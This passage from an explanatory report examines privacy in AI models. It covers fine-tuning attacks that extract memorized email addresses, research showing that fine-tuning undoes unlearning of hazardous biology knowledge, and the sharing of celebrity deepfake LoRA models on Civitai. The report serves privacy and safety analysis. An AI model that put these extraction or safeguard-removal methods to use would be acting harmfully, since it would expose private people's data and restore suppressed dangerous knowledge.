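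The most informative test used a second copy of GPT-2 Medium that had never trained on the 100 targets. It still produced 13 percent of the addresses, because the names in this dataset were taken from the addresses and often revealed them. The researchers then applied the same weight changes to both copies. The share of addresses produced by the copy that had trained on the targets rose from 42 to 63 percent, while the other copy's share stayed at 13 percent. If fine-tuning had only taught the models a better way to guess, both should have improved.

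Chen and colleagues report no comparable test for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it is unclear how many of the 699 addresses it had memorized rather than guessed. GPT-3.5 Turbo is far more capable than GPT-2 Medium and could probably guess more than 13 percent of them.

Cooper makes a similar criticism of the paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reports that fine-tuned commercial models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some copyrighted books. The figure includes matches as short as five words, while researchers usually require 50 tokens, or about 37 words. It also combines the matches from 100 attempts at each excerpt, and the prompts contained detailed summaries that sometimes repeated phrases from the book. Without a test on books the models had never trained on, nobody can tell how many of the short matches were coincidences. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, some of them hundreds of words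 long, are real memorization.

### Where recovery failed

The attack in *Sleeping Secrets* barely worked when names gave no clue to the addresses. A model trained on invented names paired with random 12-character addresses learned 95 percent of the target addresses. After further training on Wikipedia articles, it recalled 1 percent, and fine-tuning on its own guesses left that figure at 1 percent.

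An earlier version of the attack used real addresses from outside Enron's domain. This raised recovery only from 46 to 47 percent, but fine-tuning on real pairs raised it to 81 percent. Much of the information was therefore still recoverable, although the model's own guesses weren't good enough to recover it. An address made from Ines's first name and surname would be more exposed to this attack than a random account number, though the number could still be at risk from an attacker with some genuine records.

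Recovery also failed after explicit unlearning. Li and colleagues used negative preference optimization, which trains a model to assign low probability to chosen answers, to make two versions of GPT-2 Medium. These recalled 71 and 32 percent of the targets before the attack, and 71.3 and 32 percent after it.

In all these experiments, the model first learned the private data well and later stopped producing some of it. Deduplication and caps instead reduce how much the model learns about a person, so the experiments apply to them only by analogy. The experiments do show that a developer can't confirm a cap worked just by prompting the finished model, because fine-tuning might bring out information that the prompts missed.

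### Addresses that appeared only once

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence on deduplicated data in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*. They inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia passages so that each address appeared exactly once, then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the passages. They saved a copy of the model after each tenth of training and gave each copy 25,000 short prompts taken from random web pages.

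Some addresses were missing from the output of the copy saved just after the model trained on them but appeared in the output of a later copy, even though the model had not processed them again in between. This effect, called assisted memorization, accounted for up to a third of the memorized addresses in the experiments. Tests with other models and data showed similar trends.

Text containing similar names seems to be the trigger. The researchers found 177 such cases, removed the later training text that contained names from those addresses, and repeated that part of the training. All but ten of the addresses stopped appearing. A model might therefore start to output Ines's address after a company fine-tunes it on ordinary documents about other people called Ines or Moreau, even if nobody attacks it.

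This matters for deduplication, because even a perfectly deduplicated dataset has one copy of each address. It also matters for a cap of one example per person, the strictest cap possible without leaving people out. But the experiment covers only one fine-tuning run on a small dataset, where one address makes up a much larger share of the data than it would in pretraining. Some of the addresses may also be guesses, since the later text often supplied the name.

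The same study found that one person's exposure can depend on what happens to other people's data. The researchers removed every address that a model had output and fine-tuned the original model again on the rest. The new model output addresses that the first one hadn't. They had to do this four times before the same prompts produced no more addresses. Adding people's data could also expose people who were already in the dataset. A model fine-tuned on half the addresses output 57 of them, while a model fine-tuned on all of them output 283, and some of the increase came from addresses in both datasets.

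If a developer honors an opt-out request from one of Ines's colleagues and retrains the model, the new model could become more likely to reveal Ines's address. Differential privacy limits this problem because its guarantee for each unit holds whatever else is in the dataset. Removing the colleague's data might still change how much the model reveals about Ines, but it can't raise the effect of her own data above the guaranteed limit.

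### Reversing unlearning

Developers are interested in unlearning because retraining a large model whenever someone asks for their data to be removed would cost too much. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) tested how well three unlearning methods withstand fine-tuning. They used each method to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in Zephyr 7B, an open language model, then fine-tuned the resulting models for 200 steps of eight examples each.

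Fine-tuning restored nearly all the suppressed knowledge. Training on Wikipedia articles was enough to undo two of the methods. The third, the researchers' own, held up better against those articles but failed when the fine-tuning text was about biology. They conclude that their method doesn't effectively protect a model whose weights are public.

*Sleeping Secrets* found that unlearned addresses stayed hidden, which seems to conflict with this result, but its attack was much weaker. Li and colleagues made three passes through 50 examples, or about 19 updates of eight examples each, compared with 200 updates in the biology experiment. Their examples were also the model's own guesses, and a model trained to avoid the right answers may not generate useful examples. The addresses might well have returned with more training or with real records.

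The biology result is also only an analogy for personal data. A model learns about a subject like virology from thousands of documents that support one another, and related text can help restore what it knew. A private person's phone number may have come from a single page, with no related text that would help restore it. The result gives developers good reason to doubt that an unlearned phone number is gone, but it doesn't show how easily someone could recover it.

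Unlearning can be unreliable even if nobody fine-tunes the model afterwards. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) tested several unlearning methods that have no formal proof. Earlier studies had used the same attack for every example. This team designed a separate attack for each one, which succeeded much more often on both an image classifier and a language model. Some examples remained far more exposed than others. With two leading methods, more than half of the examples that nobody had asked to remove became more exposed. Unlearning one person's data can therefore harm other people's privacy, much as retraining did in the email experiments.

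### Leaving material out from the start

Fine-tuning has much less to restore if the model never trained on the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tasks.

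The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as models whose protections were added after pretraining. Because this text covered the subject filtered out of their pretraining data, the models were partly learning it for the first time.

This is encouraging for limits applied before training, but again only by analogy. The filter tried to remove a whole subject, while a cap of 50 leaves up to 50 examples of each person and deduplication leaves one copy of everything. To protect Ines in the same way, a developer would have to find and remove all 452 examples connected with her. Caps and deduplication should reduce what fine-tuning can bring back, but none of these studies measured by how much.

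The filtered models could still use information about biological threats when the prompt supplied it. None of the defenses the team tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplying that information in the prompt.

### Adding a person to an image generator

People can also add a likeness that an image generator never learned. Bariach and colleagues describe several techniques for this. DreamBooth, which Google researchers developed, fine-tunes a generator on a few photographs of a subject (typically three to five in the original experiments) and links them to a word that users can put in prompts.

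DreamBooth can work with far fewer images than the several hundred that Verma and colleagues estimated for pretraining. This is because it trains on the same photographs many times, so they dominate the training.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. Suppose one layer has a table W of 1,000 by 1,000 weights. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B might have 1,000 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 1,000 columns. The program then trains 32,000 numbers instead of a million. People can share these numbers as a small, separate file and add them to their own copies of the generator.

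Reference-image adapters, such as IP-Adapter, can reproduce a person's likeness without training on that person. A developer trains the adapter once to turn a picture into signals that guide the generator. A user can then supply a single photograph of someone and ask for a new picture based on it, without changing the generator's weights. The quality of the likeness varies.

Limits on the original training data can't prevent any of this. A generator trained on millions of people has learned how faces vary between people and with angle and lighting. It would learn most of this even with a cap of one photograph per person, and a good generator trained with differential privacy would have to learn it too. The new photographs add what a particular person looks like, and a differential privacy guarantee doesn't cover them because they weren't in the data it protects.

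The limits still restrict what someone can do with only a name. If the original model never learned Ines's face, a stranger has to find photographs of her before making fake ones. That is somewhat difficult if the person has few pictures online, but hardly difficult if they have a public social media account.

### Shared models of real people

Once someone has made such a model, others can use it without finding any photographs. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examines Civitai, a website where people share customized image generators. It counts more than 34,000 models that their creators had tagged as depicting a celebrity. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, or more than 400 times each on average. About 80 percent of the models were LoRA files.

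Of the 100 most downloaded models tagged "celebrity", 97 depicted identifiable women, one a man and two mixed groups. Almost half of the people who uploaded such models had shared only one, so the practice extends beyond a few experts. Uploads were also increasing, with almost 2,400 new models in December 2024.

The count depends on creators' labels, so it misses untagged models and those that people kept private or shared elsewhere. It also can't show how many private individuals other people have depicted in this way. Bariach and colleagues warn that LoRA extends the risks from public figures to private people. They cite earlier deepfake research in which people depicted in sexual images had trouble at work or finding a job.

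### Hosted fine-tuning and open weights

A developer's control after release depends mainly on who holds the weights. With hosted fine-tuning, customers upload data and use the resulting model through the provider's servers. With open weights, anyone can download the model and change it on their own computer.

| Control | Hosted fine-tuning | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Screen the fine-tuning data | Provider can do it | Developer can't |
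| Test the fine-tuned model for leaks | Provider can do it | Only if the user chooses to |
| Apply unlearning again afterwards | Provider can do it | Only if the user chooses to |
| Withdraw the model | Provider can do it | Existing copies remain |

Providers don't necessarily use these powers. In 2023, Chen and colleagues found the fine-tuning services of OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure unprotected against their attack. They reported the problem to both companies, and OpenAI acknowledged it. Those results are three years old and don't show how well current services would resist the attack.

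Screening the uploaded data is difficult. A provider could block lists of names and email addresses, but many businesses have good reasons to fine-tune on customer records. It could also look for records from its own training data, which would catch the ten genuine pairs in the Janus attack. But the *Sleeping Secrets* attack worked with invented people, whom this check would miss. And in Borkar and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on ordinary text was enough to make the model output other people's addresses.

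Testing the finished model avoids some of these problems. A provider could give the original and fine-tuned models the same prompts and compare how much training data each one reveals. Unlike most outsiders, the provider can check the answers against the training data. The test would cover only the prompts used, and running thousands of them on every customer's model would add to the cost.

A provider could also offer prompting without fine-tuning. Li and colleagues put genuine pairs of names and addresses in the prompt instead of training on them, and GPT-2 Medium's recall fell from 42 percent to 22 percent with one pair and 11 percent with 20 pairs. Newer models are much better at learning from examples in a prompt, so the result may not hold for them.

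McKinney and colleagues suggest a low-overhead way to maintain unlearning on a hosted service. The provider saves the change u that unlearning makes to the model's weights, then adds u again after a customer fine-tunes the model. In tests, this suppressed much of the biology knowledge that fine-tuning had restored, even when the fine-tuning used the text the model was supposed to forget. It worked better with their own unlearning method than with the two others. Anyone running a downloaded copy could skip this step, and the researchers haven't tested it on facts about real people.

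Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can rely only on the protections it put in place beforehand. A differential privacy guarantee still holds for every downloaded copy, and material that was never in the training data remains absent until someone supplies it. Refusals and unlearning offer much weaker protection, because users can remove them with further training.

For likenesses, the remaining controls apply to what people share. A website can delete models of people who haven't agreed to be depicted, but it can't delete copies users have already downloaded. Bariach and colleagues argue that most harm from a likeness comes from distributing it rather than generating it, so removing shared images and models can still help.

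Watermarks may help people prove that someone has misused their photographs. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Protect-Your-IP*, consider it inherently difficult to stop people from making personalized portraits, and focus on tracing the portraits afterwards. Their method adds an invisible mark to a portrait before its owner posts it online. If someone fine-tunes a generator on the marked portraits, a decoder can recover the mark from the pictures the generator produces. They report that this worked in tests on celebrity portraits.

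The decoder learns to find the mark in the output of known personalization methods, so it may be less reliable with new ones. The mark also has to be in the photographs before anyone copies them. Ines could mark portraits she posts from now on, but this would not help with the 17 photographs already in the dataset. Other people took and posted those, and anyone who has copies can use the unmarked versions.
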